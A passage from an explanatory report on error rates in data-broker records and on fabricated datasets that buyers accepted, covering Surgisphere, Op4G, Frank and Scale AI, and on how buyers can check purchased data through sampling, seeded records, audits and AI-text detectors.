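For advertising this is a reasonable defence, because an unreliable guess can still be useful. Neumann and colleagues estimate that the ad-buying platforms' targeting raised the cost of an online video advert by 58% and the number of viewers in the target audience by 123%. The targeting was not worth the money for cheap banner adverts, where it raised costs by 151%. The defence fails when a buyer treats the same guess as a fact about one person.

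Brokers also have an incentive to put people in more categories, because they can then sell each person's data more often. Arielle Garcia, a former advertising executive, told The Record that she had seen one person in both a likely Republican donor audience and a likely Democratic one. Scott McKinley, who used to evaluate brokers at the audience-measurement company Nielsen, said the data there was "half wrong all the time", though he now runs a company that sells accuracy testing.

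Property brokers tend to advertise coverage. Cotality claims 99.9% of its market and ATTOM more than 158 million parcels of land, but neither figure measures accuracy. Public records contain mistakes too, and brokers sometimes correct them, so Smith and colleagues checked the deeds for 37 disagreements per broker between its data and county records. The county was right in 33 of the Cotality cases and 36 of the ATTOM cases.

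Buyers can seldom compare brokers by name. In *Cybercasing 2.0* (2018), researchers bought data on a list of people, and their spot checks suggested that it was of marginal quality, but their contract appeared to forbid them to identify the seller. Neumann and colleagues could not name their 19 brokers either, so a company cannot tell from their study which one identified men correctly 62.7% of the time.

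### What these rates mean for an AI developer

The error rates run from about 1.5% for house prices to 40% or more for some inferred traits. Brokers took prices fairly directly from public documents, matched people across databases to get their ages, and guessed traits from behaviour. It makes sense that errors would increase in that order, but the studies used different methods, years and countries, so this is only a rough guide. A developer should at least ask a broker which fields it copied, which it matched and which it inferred.

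Error rates also don't measure harm. A banner advert costs about $4.20 per thousand showings, so an advertiser loses less than half a cent when a wrong label sends one to the wrong person. That person may even welcome the error. Rao, Schaub and Sadeh (2015), in *What do they know about me*, found errors in all eight profiles they examined, and one participant said he was happy there were so many. The same records could cause serious harm if an assistant used them to help a lender or a clinic. For those uses, a 1.5% error rate in house prices may matter more than a 40% error rate in hobbies.

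The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. A model trained on QuoteWizard's leads could learn that people who shop for insurance are usually 65 inches tall and weigh 175 pounds. An assistant grounded in the leads would state that height and weight as facts about a particular customer.

None of these audits tested data that a broker had sold for training an AI model. Most concern marketing data. Only the insurance study bought health-related records, and it covers three sellers. Smith and colleagues cite earlier audits of phone-location data, which found that quality and coverage differed considerably between brokers. Gueorguieva and colleagues explain that California's compulsory audits will test compliance with the Delete Act, not accuracy.

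### A study that would settle the question

Researchers could start with the 32 brokers that told California they sell to generative AI developers. They could recruit 3,000 volunteers, including enough poorer people and members of minorities to measure error rates for each group separately, and ask each volunteer to document facts such as their birth date, employer, address and home purchase price. They would then buy each broker's records on the volunteers, on the terms it offers to AI developers. Because the volunteers consent, checking their records would not intrude on them.

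The researchers could test all 32 brokers against one set of true answers. To measure an error rate of around 5% to within one percentage point, they would need about 1,800 matched people per broker, so 3,000 volunteers would allow for many missing records. At $20 per volunteer and Experian's old minimum order of $500 per broker, the payments would total about $76,000, before staff costs. Brokers might refuse the orders or forbid the researchers to name them, in which case a regulator would probably have to commission the study.

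For each field, the researchers should record whether the broker copied, matched, inferred or filled in the value, along with the price and any warranty. They should then build two indexes, one from the records as delivered and one from the corrected records, and ask an assistant the same questions with each. The difference between the answers would show how many errors reach users. Training two small models on the same two sets of records would show how many errors reach users through training.

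The contractual view would be much stronger if errors were rare, or if brokers that charged more or gave warranties sold clearly more accurate data. The argument for a seller's duty would be much stronger if accuracy were unrelated to price or warranties and the same errors appeared in many brokers' files. If most errors had no effect in ordinary use but changed a system's answers about loans or medicines, that would favour requiring buyers to check data according to the stakes.

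## Fabricated datasets that buyers accepted, and how they were exposed

Most of the errors those audits found look like guesses or mistakes. Fabricated data consists of invented or falsely attributed records presented as observations of the world. Fabrication is harder to catch than a mistake because the seller is trying to hide it.

The four views differ on whether ordinary diligence is enough to stop fabrication. Ordinary diligence means the checks a sensible buyer makes before paying, such as asking about the seller's reputation, counting the records and looking for odd values. If these checks usually work, buyers can protect themselves, as the contractual view assumes. If they usually fail, a legal duty to check would have to require more expensive checks, or someone other than the buyer would have to do the checking.

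### Surgisphere's hospital records

On 22 May 2020 the medical journal The Lancet published a study of 96,032 Covid-19 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. It linked hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs that doctors were trying against Covid-19, to heart problems. The records came from Surgisphere, a small Illinois company founded by Sapan Desai, who was one of the paper's four authors. This was therefore a collaboration and not an ordinary sale, but the other three authors were in much the same position as a buyer, because their conclusions depended on records his company supplied.

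The researchers who used Surgisphere's data seem to have checked very little. A paper based on the data appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine, and its authors later wrote that they had not all had access to the raw data. Reviewers at that journal and at The Lancet, which published another paper based on the data, did not stop publication.

Outside readers found problems within days. The study had more Australian cases than Australia had recorded at the time. Surgisphere replied that a hospital that had recently joined its database had listed itself as Australasian by mistake. Thomas Lumley, a statistician, pointed out that this one hospital would have needed 546 Covid-19 patients by 14 April.

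Other readers looked at the company. *A peer-reviewed study that probably used fabricated data*, a 30 May blog post on freerangestats.info, compared Surgisphere's claims with what anyone could find online.

| Surgisphere's claim | What a reader could find |
|---|---|
| It had connected its software to the patient records of 671 hospitals | Six staff on LinkedIn: the chief executive, three people in sales and two science editors |
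| It had sold the software to all of those hospitals | An estimate by Dun & Bradstreet that its revenue was $45,245 |
| It held records of 63,315 hospital cases in North America | That number would have been a clear majority of all such cases there |
| Its software won a hospital federation's grand prize in 2015 | The prize went to Texas Children's Hospital, and the software came out in 2019 |

Any one of these could have an innocent explanation. Engineers may not use LinkedIn, and Dun & Bradstreet's estimate may be wrong. But the post's estimate of at least $300,000 per installation implies sales of about $200 million. An honest mistake is unlikely to explain a gap that large, which was visible without access to patient records.

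Hundreds of researchers signed open letters to the two journals, according to Offord's *Concerns Build Over Surgisphere’s COVID-19 Dataset*, and in early June both journals published warnings about the papers. By then Desai's co-authors had commissioned an independent review, with his consent. The reviewers asked for the full dataset, the hospital contracts and the complete report of an audit of Surgisphere. As Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) explain in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*, the company refused because handing these over would break its agreements with clients, and the reviewers withdrew. The three co-authors retracted the Lancet paper two weeks after it appeared, and the New England Journal paper was retracted at the same time.

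The retraction doesn't prove that Surgisphere invented the records. Mehra and colleagues wrote only that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources". Surgisphere's refusal to transfer the hospital records is weak evidence of fraud by itself, because an honest company might also have had to refuse. But a company with 671 real customers could probably have found a few willing to confirm that they had supplied data, which would have revealed nothing about any patient. The blog's author promised to withdraw the accusation if Surgisphere named the hospitals.

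The most serious known effect was on people who had no dealings with Surgisphere. The World Health Organization paused hydroxychloroquine testing in its Solidarity trial after the paper came out, and announced on 3 June that testing would resume.

### Op4G's "ants"

Surgisphere's claims were so large that outsiders doubted them. Op4G, a market research company in New Hampshire, sold much more ordinary data, and its clients kept buying it for years.

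Op4G paid a panel of people a small amount for each survey they took and sent the answers to clients. Ryan Stoudt, who worked in sales there, later admitted his part in a fraud. According to his *Plea Agreement* (2025), in the U.S. District Court, District of New Hampshire, three colleagues agreed in about 2014 to make up answers to increase revenue. They and others recruited employees, relatives and friends to take surveys repeatedly while posing as ordinary participants. The conspirators called these people "ants", and some lived in Serbia, India and Brazil. From about 2018 the group moved the business to a new company, Slice.

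Some clients threw out surveys that were completed too quickly or came repeatedly from the same internet address. They also used screener questions, which are meant to admit only the kind of person the client wants to study. The conspirators knew about these checks. They told the ants how long to spend on a survey and how to answer the screeners, and encouraged them to hide their addresses with virtual private networks, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million* explains.

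A March 2020 email from Stoudt shows how easily a screener fails. It announced a survey for adults with psoriasis or psoriatic arthritis. The survey paid $6 and was estimated to take five minutes, a rate of about $72 an hour, although Stoudt had tried it himself and thought it took two to three. The client wanted certain numbers of people who were taking a type of drug called a biologic, had stopped or had never started. Stoudt wrote that these quotas depended on "the response, not the respondent". An ant could therefore qualify by giving the right answers, and nobody would ask for proof that they had the disease.

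Real patients of this kind are hard to find, so a client would pay a company to find them, but that difficulty also gave the company a reason to invent them. Prosecutors allege that Op4G's scheme began because it struggled to recruit people for certain projects.

The conspirators sometimes mixed invented answers with real ones, which they called "scrambling the eggs". Suppose a drug company buys 1,000 answers, 600 from patients and 400 from ants who answer more or less at random. Among the patients, 30% stopped treatment because of its cost. If the ants pick one of four reasons at random, about 25% of them will choose cost, and the combined figure will be about 28%. If the survey also asks about a side effect that 2% of the patients have had, and half of the ants tick "yes", the combined figure will be about 21%, more than ten times the true rate. A client who compared the first result with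 an earlier survey would see nothing wrong, and might trust the second result more as a result.

According to the plea agreement, invented answers helped produce about 90% of the two companies' revenue over the last six years. The companies billed more than $10 million for work containing invented answers between 2014 and early 2025.

### Eleven years before the customers knew

Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* credits Kristen Tripphahn with discovering the fraud at Op4G about six months after she became the company's chief operating officer in February 2022. No client had exposed it in the eight years it had been going on. Most clients could not have known until April 2025, when prosecutors unsealed an indictment of eight people. Retraction Watch says the fraud ended in 2023, but by the plea agreement's dates, Slice was still sending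 out tainted bills more than two years after Tripphahn's discovery.

David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, had more reason than most buyers to trust Op4G. He had used the company in 2013, before the fraud began, and was pleased with the data. He also knew two of the conspirators. Frank Hayden, the chief operating officer, lived in the same town, and Stoudt would stop by for burgers when visiting. In 2020 Victorson hired Op4G for a mindfulness study funded by the US National Institutes of Health. His team was about to publish the results when a colleague sent him the announcement of the indictment.

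An FBI agent told Victorson that not all of the data was fake, but that there was no way to tell how much of his was. So the team collected everything again and redid the analysis. The main findings held, although the numbers changed slightly, but Victorson could not have known that without paying for the data twice. Invented answers could still distort other studies. Op4G may have put few of them into this one, or its main questions may have been the kind that random answers barely affect.

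Other buyers had already published studies that used Op4G data. In June 2026 the Journal of Adolescent and Young Adult Oncology retracted a 2023 study of how social media supports young adults with cancer. The researchers could not establish that Op4G had given them invented answers, but they no longer had confidence in their conclusions. A University of Chicago team had used Op4G to survey 3,200 people for two studies during the pandemic. The university told Retraction Watch that it would make any appropriate corrections.

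Four people have pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Hayden pleaded guilty on 2 February 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Illinois Man Pleads Guilty for Role in International Fraudulent Market Survey Conspiracy* (2026). Daniel Harriman pleaded guilty on 24 February and Stoudt in early March. The Justice Department's *Third Man Pleads Guilty* gives sentencing dates for these three in May and June 2026, but there appear to be no public reports of the sentences. Frank Nappo pleaded guilty in August. WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme* (2026) reports that investigators count at least 64 victims, including Google and Seattle Children's Hospital. There is no sign that Google bought the answers to train AI.

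Stoudt agreed to be liable for at least $9.5 million in restitution, jointly with any others the court orders to pay. That is close to the amount billed, but clients will recover it only if the defendants have the money. Op4G closed in about 2022, so even a client with a sound warranty would have had nobody to claim against by the time it learned of the fraud. The restitution also leaves out much of the loss, such as the years Victorson's team spent repeating its work.

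### JPMorgan and the student list

In 2021, JPMorgan Chase paid $175 million for Frank, a start-up that helped American students fill in the government's application for financial aid. The bank bought the company rather than licensing its data, but it wanted Frank's customers, and the evidence that they existed was a dataset.

Charlie Javice, Frank's founder, told JPMorgan that 4.25 million people had opened accounts and given at least their names, email addresses and phone numbers. The real number was about 300,000. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Startup CEO Charlie Javice Sentenced To 85 Months In Prison*, when the bank asked for proof, Javice and a colleague, Olivier Amar, asked Frank's director of engineering to generate artificial customers. The director questioned whether this was legal and declined. Javice then hired an outside data scientist to do it.

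The bank never examined the file directly. In its lawsuit, it said Javice had objected to sharing customers' details because of their privacy. The two sides agreed to send the file to the data broker Acxiom instead. Acxiom correctly reported that the file had more than 4.25 million rows.

JPMorgan paid Acxiom $1,695 for this work, or about one dollar for every $100,000 it spent on Frank. *JPMorgan set to relive ‘huge mistake’ at Javice fraud trial* (Van Voris and Levitt, 2025) reports that an expert hired by Amar's defence called the exercise "surprisingly limited". The defence wanted to show that the bank had not relied on the customer numbers. But Matthew Toland, an Acxiom executive, supported the point when he testified that the bank had twice turned down chances to verify the numbers, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Chose Not to Verify Javice’s User Data, Witness Says* (2025).

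The bank may have been in a hurry, since a competitor was also considering Frank. Javice's lawyers said that Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, had told her in July 2021 that he thought the bank should "get the deal done". They also argued that the merger documents made no promise about the number of users. If so, the bank had neither checked the most important fact nor obtained a warranty for it.

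Even the more thorough check that JPMorgan declined might have failed if Javice had sent Acxiom a different list. While the data scientist was inventing customers, Javice and Amar bought a list of 4.5 million actual students for $105,000, about two cents each, and then bought more data to fill in missing fields. A search for those names in other databases would have found plenty of matches, because the people were real and so, presumably, were most of their details. The only way to discover that they weren't Frank's customers would have been to ask them whether they had ever used Frank. Because more than nine in ten of the supposed customers were false, a couple of dozen phone calls would almost certainly have been enough.

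JPMorgan tested the data by accident. After the purchase, its staff asked for the customer list to advertise to the students, and Javice gave them the one she had bought. The bank said in its lawsuit that it sent a test mailing to about 400,000 of the addresses and that most of the messages bounced. The fraud came out within about a year because the bank used the data for something that depended on the people being customers. If the bank had only used the list to train a model of students' finances, it might never have noticed.

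JPMorgan dismissed Javice and Amar in late 2022, and a jury convicted both in March 2025. In September 2025 a judge sentenced Javice to 85 months in prison and ordered her and Amar to repay $287.5 million, well over the purchase price. Javice's engineering director had known of the plan before the sale, and Tripphahn knew of Op4G's fraud well before its clients did. A buyer that interviews the seller's technical staff without executives present may learn of fraud early.

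### Scale AI's spam

In the case closest to AI training, Scale AI's contractors submitted gibberish and chatbot-written text for a Google project called "Bulba Experts", as the magazine Inc. reported in mid-2025. Google was supposed to get work by people with advanced knowledge of their fields. Like Op4G's psoriasis patients, such people are scarce, and a client can't easily identify them from their answers alone.

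Landymore reports that supervisors at Scale tried to catch what staff called "spam" by running submissions through ZeroGPT, a program meant to recognise text from ChatGPT. Scale removed or refused contractors from whole countries, including Kenya, Pakistan, Egypt and Venezuela, which would have excluded honest specialists too. Some of the people it caught came back through virtual private networks. A former manager recalled that Scale once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. The manager said there were too few staff to track them all down, and many were paid anyway.

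Scale disputes the story and says it removed the spam before delivery. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes Scale spokesman Joe Osborne as saying the article was full of inaccuracies.

Scale's account and the documents can both be correct, because the documents cover what contractors submitted and Scale's answer covers what Google received. Scale's detailed records of its spam problem show that it was at least looking for spam. But filtering depends on the people and programs doing it, and a former manager says there were too few people. Google could settle the matter by publishing how many delivered items it rejected and why, but it has no obvious reason to. Google's decision to stop working with Scale is not evidence either way, because it came after Meta, a competitor, had bought 49% of the company.

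A separate leak suggests that cheating was a familiar problem at Scale. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found 85 Scale project documents, totaling thousands of pages, open to anyone with the link. One file was named "move all cheating taskers". Outsiders could also edit some of the documents. This was an integrity problem as well as a confidentiality one, because anyone who changed the instructions could have changed what honest contractors wrote.

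### Accounts for sale

A client that insisted on verified experts would still have to trust that the verified person did the work. In *Scams and Shadow Workers*, AlgorithmWatch investigated a market in which people buy, sell and rent accounts on Scale's platform Outlier and similar sites such as CrowdGen and Prolific. Outlier pays according to local wages, so an account registered in Canada or Spain is worth far more than one registered in India. The account's owner passes the identity check, someone in a poorer country does the work, and the two split the pay.

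Reporters tested this under false names. One, posing as a Spanish resident called Bartolome, heard from a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an account with Bartolome's identity. Because Outlier blocks the better-known VPNs, the man used a residential proxy, which makes a connection appear to come from somebody's home. Outlier texted the Spanish phone to ask for a photograph of an identity document. The reporters stopped there, so they did not find out whether the account would have passed. Their contact said he prepared ten such accounts a day.

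The reporters then tried to buy an account. The seller asked for $70, then another $30 for software to avoid detection, and then $50 more. They gave up after paying $100 and receiving nothing.

In a second experiment, a reporter using the Romanian name Tudor advertised an account and offered 40% of the earnings to whoever did the work. Tudor spoke to six people in Kenya. One said he did mathematics, chemistry and biology tasks, and that the owner of a Canadian account gave him 50%. Another showed images of work done through an Italian account. A third, who managed a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he could not tell how it had detected them.

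These conversations show that the trade exists but not how large it is. Some of the sellers are evidently swindlers, and people advertising a service tend to exaggerate. The blocked accounts also show that Outlier's checks sometimes work. The company told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it monitors behaviour for signs of fraud, but it did not directly answer whether it could be sure that the person who signed up was doing the work.

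The harm from bought accounts depends on what the developer thinks it is buying. A developer that wants correct chemistry may lose nothing, since a Kenyan chemist may write better answers than the Canadian whose name is on the account. But if it wants to know how Spanish people phrase a complaint, or what a licensed Canadian nurse would advise, answers from anyone else are falsely attributed and therefore fabricated, even if each one is sensible.

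This also weakens a remedy that works well against simpler frauds. A developer can get an identifier for each contributor and ask to see ten certificates, as Calder Data's customer could, but all ten will be genuine if they belong to the people who rented out their accounts. To detect the fraud, the developer would have to interview the contributors about the answers they supposedly wrote.

### Why few cases come from AI

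Only the Scale case and the account trade concern data made for AI, and it is not known in either case what data reached a developer's model. Surgisphere's data was used in medical research, Op4G's in research and marketing, and Frank's in the sale of a company. These cases are still useful to AI developers, who buy survey answers, health records and lists of people from similar sellers, but they are not a count of frauds in the AI market.

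The lack of public AI cases probably has more to do with secrecy than with honesty. Surgisphere was exposed in two weeks because its published papers gave results and the number of hospitals, which outsiders could check against other facts. Developers seldom name the datasets they buy, and they have no equivalent of a retraction, which obliges a scientist to explain publicly what went wrong. A laboratory that finds invented answers can delete them and drop the vendor, and an announcement would only embarrass it and perhaps attract lawsuits. Users who notice a mistake in the finished model cannot trace it to a seller.

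There may also be fewer frauds to find. A developer can train a small model on a new dataset and measure whether its answers improve, a test that a hospital or a bank doesn't have. This would often expose worthless text, but not competent text that is falsely attributed.

None of the buyers in the three completed cases caught the problem before accepting the data. These cases don't establish that ordinary diligence usually fails, because a buyer that detects a fraud in time doesn't buy, and the attempt rarely becomes news. Counting rows, timing answers, asking screening questions and relying on past experience falsely reassured buyers, because each tested something the seller could control. The facts that exposed the frauds came from public information about the company, from an employee, or from the people the records described.

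| Case | What the recipient got | What it checked | Who exposed the problem | How long it took | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgisphere | Hospital records for two medical papers | Apparently little, and not all the authors saw the raw data | Outside readers, then reviewers whom Surgisphere refused | Two weeks from the Lancet paper to its retraction | Two retractions and a pause in a World Health Organization trial |
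| Op4G and Slice | Survey answers, partly invented | Speed, internet addresses and screener questions | A new chief operating officer | Eight years, and eleven until most clients could know | Over $10 million billed, at least one retraction and a repeated study |
| Frank | A company with an invented customer list | The number of rows, for $1,695 | The bank's own staff, when they tried to use the list | About a year | $175 million paid, and $287.5 million in restitution ordered |
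| Scale AI | Expert training material for Google; Scale says it removed the spam first | Not public | Journalists with internal documents | Over a year after the period the documents cover | Not public |
| Traded Outlier accounts | Work by people other than the account holders | Outlier checks identity at sign-up and monitors behaviour | Reporters under false names | Unknown | Unknown |

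## What a buyer's checks can find and what they miss

The buyers in these cases relied mostly on cheap checks, and better ones would probably have exposed the frauds. How much a law or contract can fairly require of buyers depends on what the better checks cost and which faults they find. We can test the checks on Calder Data, the fictional vendor of 48,000 answers about heat pumps, by assuming that one of its technicians made up 500 of them.

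### Checks that need only the file

The easiest check is for completeness. Software counts the files, rows and filled fields in a few minutes, and the buyer compares the totals with the contract to find truncated deliveries and missing columns. Aged Lead Store, one of the insurance lead sellers that Vekaria and colleagues tested, left the income field blank in all 200 leads it supplied, which a count would reveal. But a count doesn't show whether a value is true or invented, as the row count of Frank's customers showed. A buyer that pays only for complete rows also gives the seller a reason to fill the gaps with placeholders.

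The buyer can next look at the range of values in each column and search for duplicates and impossible entries. This would expose QuoteWizard's repeated heights and weights, a repair dated before the heat pump went on sale, or the same paragraph under two technicians' names. It takes hours instead of minutes, because an analyst has to decide what counts as odd. The analyst also has to test each column separately. The leads that Vekaria and colleagues bought came most often from California, Florida and Texas, the three states with the highest enrolment in Affordable Care Act insurance, so the geography looked right even though many of the heights and weights were placeholders.

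A buyer's checks can find an odd pattern without showing whether it is a fault. Most of NextGen's leads had incomes below $25,000 or above $97,000, with few in between. That could be a recording error or a result of how the company finds customers, and the buyer can't tell which from the file alone. Checks also miss invented records that resemble real ones in every column. Calder's 500 answers would probably pass, because the technician who made them up knows the trade.

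A buyer can find records of things that don't exist, and values that contradict each other, by comparing the file with an independent source such as a company register or another vendor's data. This costs more because the buyer has to obtain the second source and match the records. It fails if both sources share an error, as the two property brokers often did, and many records have no second source. A manufacturer could confirm that a fault code in Calder's answers exists, but nobody keeps a register of heat pump repairs. Comparison also misses genuine records with a false history, such as the real students whom Frank passed off as customers.

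### Seeded records

A buyer can test how a seller handles data by planting records whose contents it already knows. Vekaria and colleagues gave each website a different invented person's phone number, so any call to that number showed which website had passed it on. They had monitored the numbers for 30 days beforehand and received fewer than 15 calls in total. After they submitted the forms, half of the first calls came within two minutes, which showed how quickly websites passed the data on. They also bought back a lead, which showed how accurately the seller delivered data.

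Calder's customer could ask an engineer it trusts to join Calder's panel and submit 20 answers. If those answers came back reworded, incomplete or under someone else's name, the fault would lie in Calder's processing. This check would not detect the 500 invented answers, which reached Calder through a different person. The buyer also has to plant its answers while the vendor is still collecting, so the method works best for commissioned data and live feeds.

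Buyers of commissioned labels often plant test items among the real ones. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes a project in which workers labelled posts in bundles of 30. Three posts in each bundle stated which label to choose, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone who failed two of the three. If there were four possible labels, someone clicking at random would fail at least two about 84% of the time.

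Attention checks catch careless workers but not workers who hand the task to a chatbot. Xu and Malkin (2026) observe in *A Penny for Your Prompts* that language models arguably answer typical attention checks better than people do. A harder test is a real task whose answer the buyer has already confirmed, such as diagnosing a heat pump fault that the buyer's own engineer has traced. A worker without the right knowledge would be more likely to get it wrong, though a good chatbot might not.

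### How many records to trace

A back-to-source check compares a sample of records with the person, document or event each is meant to describe. For Calder, the buyer would contact the customer whose heat pump the technician supposedly repaired. At half an hour per answer, checking all 48,000 would take 24,000 hours, so the buyer has to decide how many to check.

Suppose a share *p* of the records is fabricated, and the check exposes a fabricated record with probability *s*. The chance that one randomly chosen record is fabricated and that the check exposes it is *p × s*. The chance that this doesn't happen is 1 − *p × s*, and the chance that it doesn't happen in any of *n* independent checks is (1 − *p × s*)^*n*. The chance of exposing at least one fabricated record is therefore:

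1 − (1 − *p × s*)^*n*

The table gives the smallest sample that has a 95% chance of exposing at least one.

| Share of records fabricated | The check always exposes a fabricated record (*s* = 1) | The check exposes half of them (*s* = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 29 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

When only a small share of records is fabricated, a buyer needs to check roughly 3 / (*p × s*) records to have a 95% chance of catching at least one, where *p* is the fabricated share and *s* is the chance that a check detects a fabricated record. The size of the dataset hardly matters, so 59 records test a file of 48,000 about as well as a file of 48 million. If 59 thorough checks find nothing, the buyer can be fairly confident that less than 5% of the file is fabricated, but 1% could easily be, since a sample of that size would then contain no fabricated records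 55% of the time.

Calder's 500 invented answers are about 1% of the file, so the buyer would need to check 287 answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it leaves out the 17,000 answers adapted from manufacturers' manuals, which it can compare with the manuals, it needs to check only 185 of the 31,000 that technicians wrote. Those checks would take about 93 hours and cost $4,600 at $50 an hour. The buyer should draw these answers at random rather than choose technicians and check all their work. Choosing 59 of the 140 technicians would give it only a 42% chance of including the one who invented the answers, whereas a random draw of answers is more likely to include the technicians who submitted the most.

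These figures assume that the check always works. If the buyer asks the technician instead of the customer, the technician can confirm an invented repair, so *s* is close to zero and no sample size makes up for that. Checking certificates fails against rented accounts for the same reason. The buyer also lowers *s* if it counts unanswered queries as confirmations, so it should count them as failures until the seller explains them. Genuine records will sometimes fail too, for example because a customer has forgotten the repair, so the buyer should investigate a single failure before accusing the seller.

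Once the buyer has found a fabricated record, it needs to know how many more there are. If 3 of 300 traced records prove false, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 3%. If the seller has labelled each record with its contributor, the buyer can check the rest of that contributor's work and may be able to keep everything else. Without those labels, the buyer can't separate the good records from the bad, which was the problem Op4G's clients had.

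### Who draws the sample

The formula works only if every record has the same chance of selection. A seller who chooses the records can leave out all the fabricated ones, which makes *p* zero in the sample whatever it is in the file. Even an honest seller tends to send its best-documented records, because they are the easiest to find.

The buyer should get the final file first and keep a checksum of it, then choose records with a random number generator and ask the seller for their sources. It should not accept substitutes for records whose sources the seller can't find, since those are the most likely to be false. Where possible, the buyer should look up the sources' contact details itself, because a repair company's number in a public directory is better evidence than a mobile number from the seller.

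Mixing real records with invented ones, as Op4G did, keeps the averages believable and lowers *p*, so the buyer has to trace more records. If Op4G's invented respondents made up 40% of a survey, six effective checks would be enough, but at 1% the buyer would need 299.

But mixing invented records with real ones also reduces what a dishonest seller gains. A vendor that invents 1% of its records saves only about 1% of the cost of collecting them. A fraud has to be fairly large to be worthwhile, and large frauds are easy to find, so a few dozen well-chosen checks would protect most buyers against sellers who invent data to save money. They don't protect against a single careless contributor or someone who wants to damage the model and needs only a few records to do it.

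### Auditing how the seller collects

The most expensive check is an audit of the seller's collection. Auditors read its contracts with suppliers, compare payments with the people it claims to have paid, and interview those who gathered the data. They can discover that nobody consented, that the supplier had no right to sell, or that one person produced work credited to many. These faults may not be visible in the finished records. At Op4G, an auditor who compared survey payments with the supposed respondents might have noticed that employees' friends and relatives kept appearing.

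An audit takes days of skilled work and needs the seller's cooperation, so it makes sense mainly for large purchases or when several buyers share the cost. Tracing shows whether particular records are true, while an audit shows whether the process that made them is likely to produce true ones, so the buyer needs some tracing even after a favourable audit. A badly run process can also produce a good batch. Auditors can ask for evidence that exists only if the seller recorded it at the time, such as how each answer was typed. Such evidence matters most when a buyer wants to know whether a person wrote the text.

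### Telling AI-written examples from human ones

Several companies sell programs that estimate whether a chatbot wrote a text. The programs' error rates depend heavily on the kind of text. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two leading detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 abstracts of published papers and on versions that Google's Gemini 3 Flash had rewritten.

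| Text | Result | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts published in 2013–15, before chatbots | Wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% |
| Abstracts published in 2023–25 | Flagged, rightly or wrongly | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Abstracts that Gemini wrote from the paper | Missed | 2.6–2.7% | 14.9–15.7% |
| Human abstracts that Gemini lightly rewrote | Missed | 19.9–35.6% | 51.5–62.4% |
| All of Gemini's versions, after software disguised them | Missed | 96.6–98.5% | 96.0–96.1% |

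Nobody knows how many of the recent abstracts a chatbot helped to write, so the second row doesn't measure errors. Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent abstracts in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Theologians may use chatbots more than chemists do, but Karr and colleagues also found that texts with many long and academic words got higher scores.

Other tests are more favourable. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that both detectors correctly classified 200 human texts and every unedited text from three recent models. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false alarms on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero's false alarm rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and lower-confidence verdicts. A buyer who wants to catch partly AI-written text therefore has to accept many more false alarms.

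Detectors work less well on the kind of text that scraping companies sell. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set detectors to a false alarm rate of 1% on standard test texts and found higher rates on real web pages. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, apparently because the detectors reacted to page templates instead of the writing. Calder's answers might cause the same problem if its technicians all filled in the same form.

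Even a good detector is often wrong about the individual answers it flags when few answers are AI-written. Suppose a detector misses 3% of AI-written answers and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and Calder delivers 10,000 answers, of which 100 are AI-written. The detector flags 97 of those and 99 of the human ones, so about half of the flagged answers are human-written. If 3,000 of the answers were AI-written, it would flag 2,910 of them and 70 human ones, and about 98% of the flagged answers would be AI-written.

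A detector is therefore more useful for judging a vendor's whole delivery than for rejecting one person's work. If the buyer knows the detector's error rates on the same kind of text, it can estimate what share of the delivery is AI-written by subtracting the expected false alarms and correcting for the misses. To measure those rates, the buyer could watch ten technicians write 20 answers each, have several chatbots answer the same questions, and run the detector on both sets.

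Records of how people produced a text can be better evidence of AI use than the text itself. Xu and Malkin paid 250 people on two platforms to answer a survey about drones and recorded their copying, pasting and other activity. They suspected AI use if someone repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted using a chatbot. In the standard version of the survey, they suspected 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Two people who read the answers without seeing these records mostly reached the same conclusions, but they accepted 11 of the people Xu and Malkin suspected and suspected six others.

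Xu and Malkin also added open questions to see whether the suspects answered differently. Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspects chose a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 participants. The suspects also did worse on a simple comprehension question: 67.4% answered correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. This is surprising because chatbots can answer it easily. Xu and Malkin think the suspects may have used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest. When the researchers blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk, AI use appeared to fall, but 29.4% of the answers were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

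The researchers could only suspect who had used a chatbot in all these comparisons. Even so, the platforms differed so much that a buyer should ask any vendor of human writing where it recruits. Speed is a poor guide to chatbot use, since the suspected users took a median of about ten minutes and the others about six, and even that difference could be chance.

Many researchers who commission text treat unusually fast work as a sign that it was written by AI. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from paid workers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers, 28 had used speed as a sign and only five had used a detector. Six kept the suspect answers in their data unlabelled, so anyone who later buys or reuses the data won't know which answers were suspect. They conclude that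 reliably separating human answers from AI-assisted ones in this setting is "not yet feasible".

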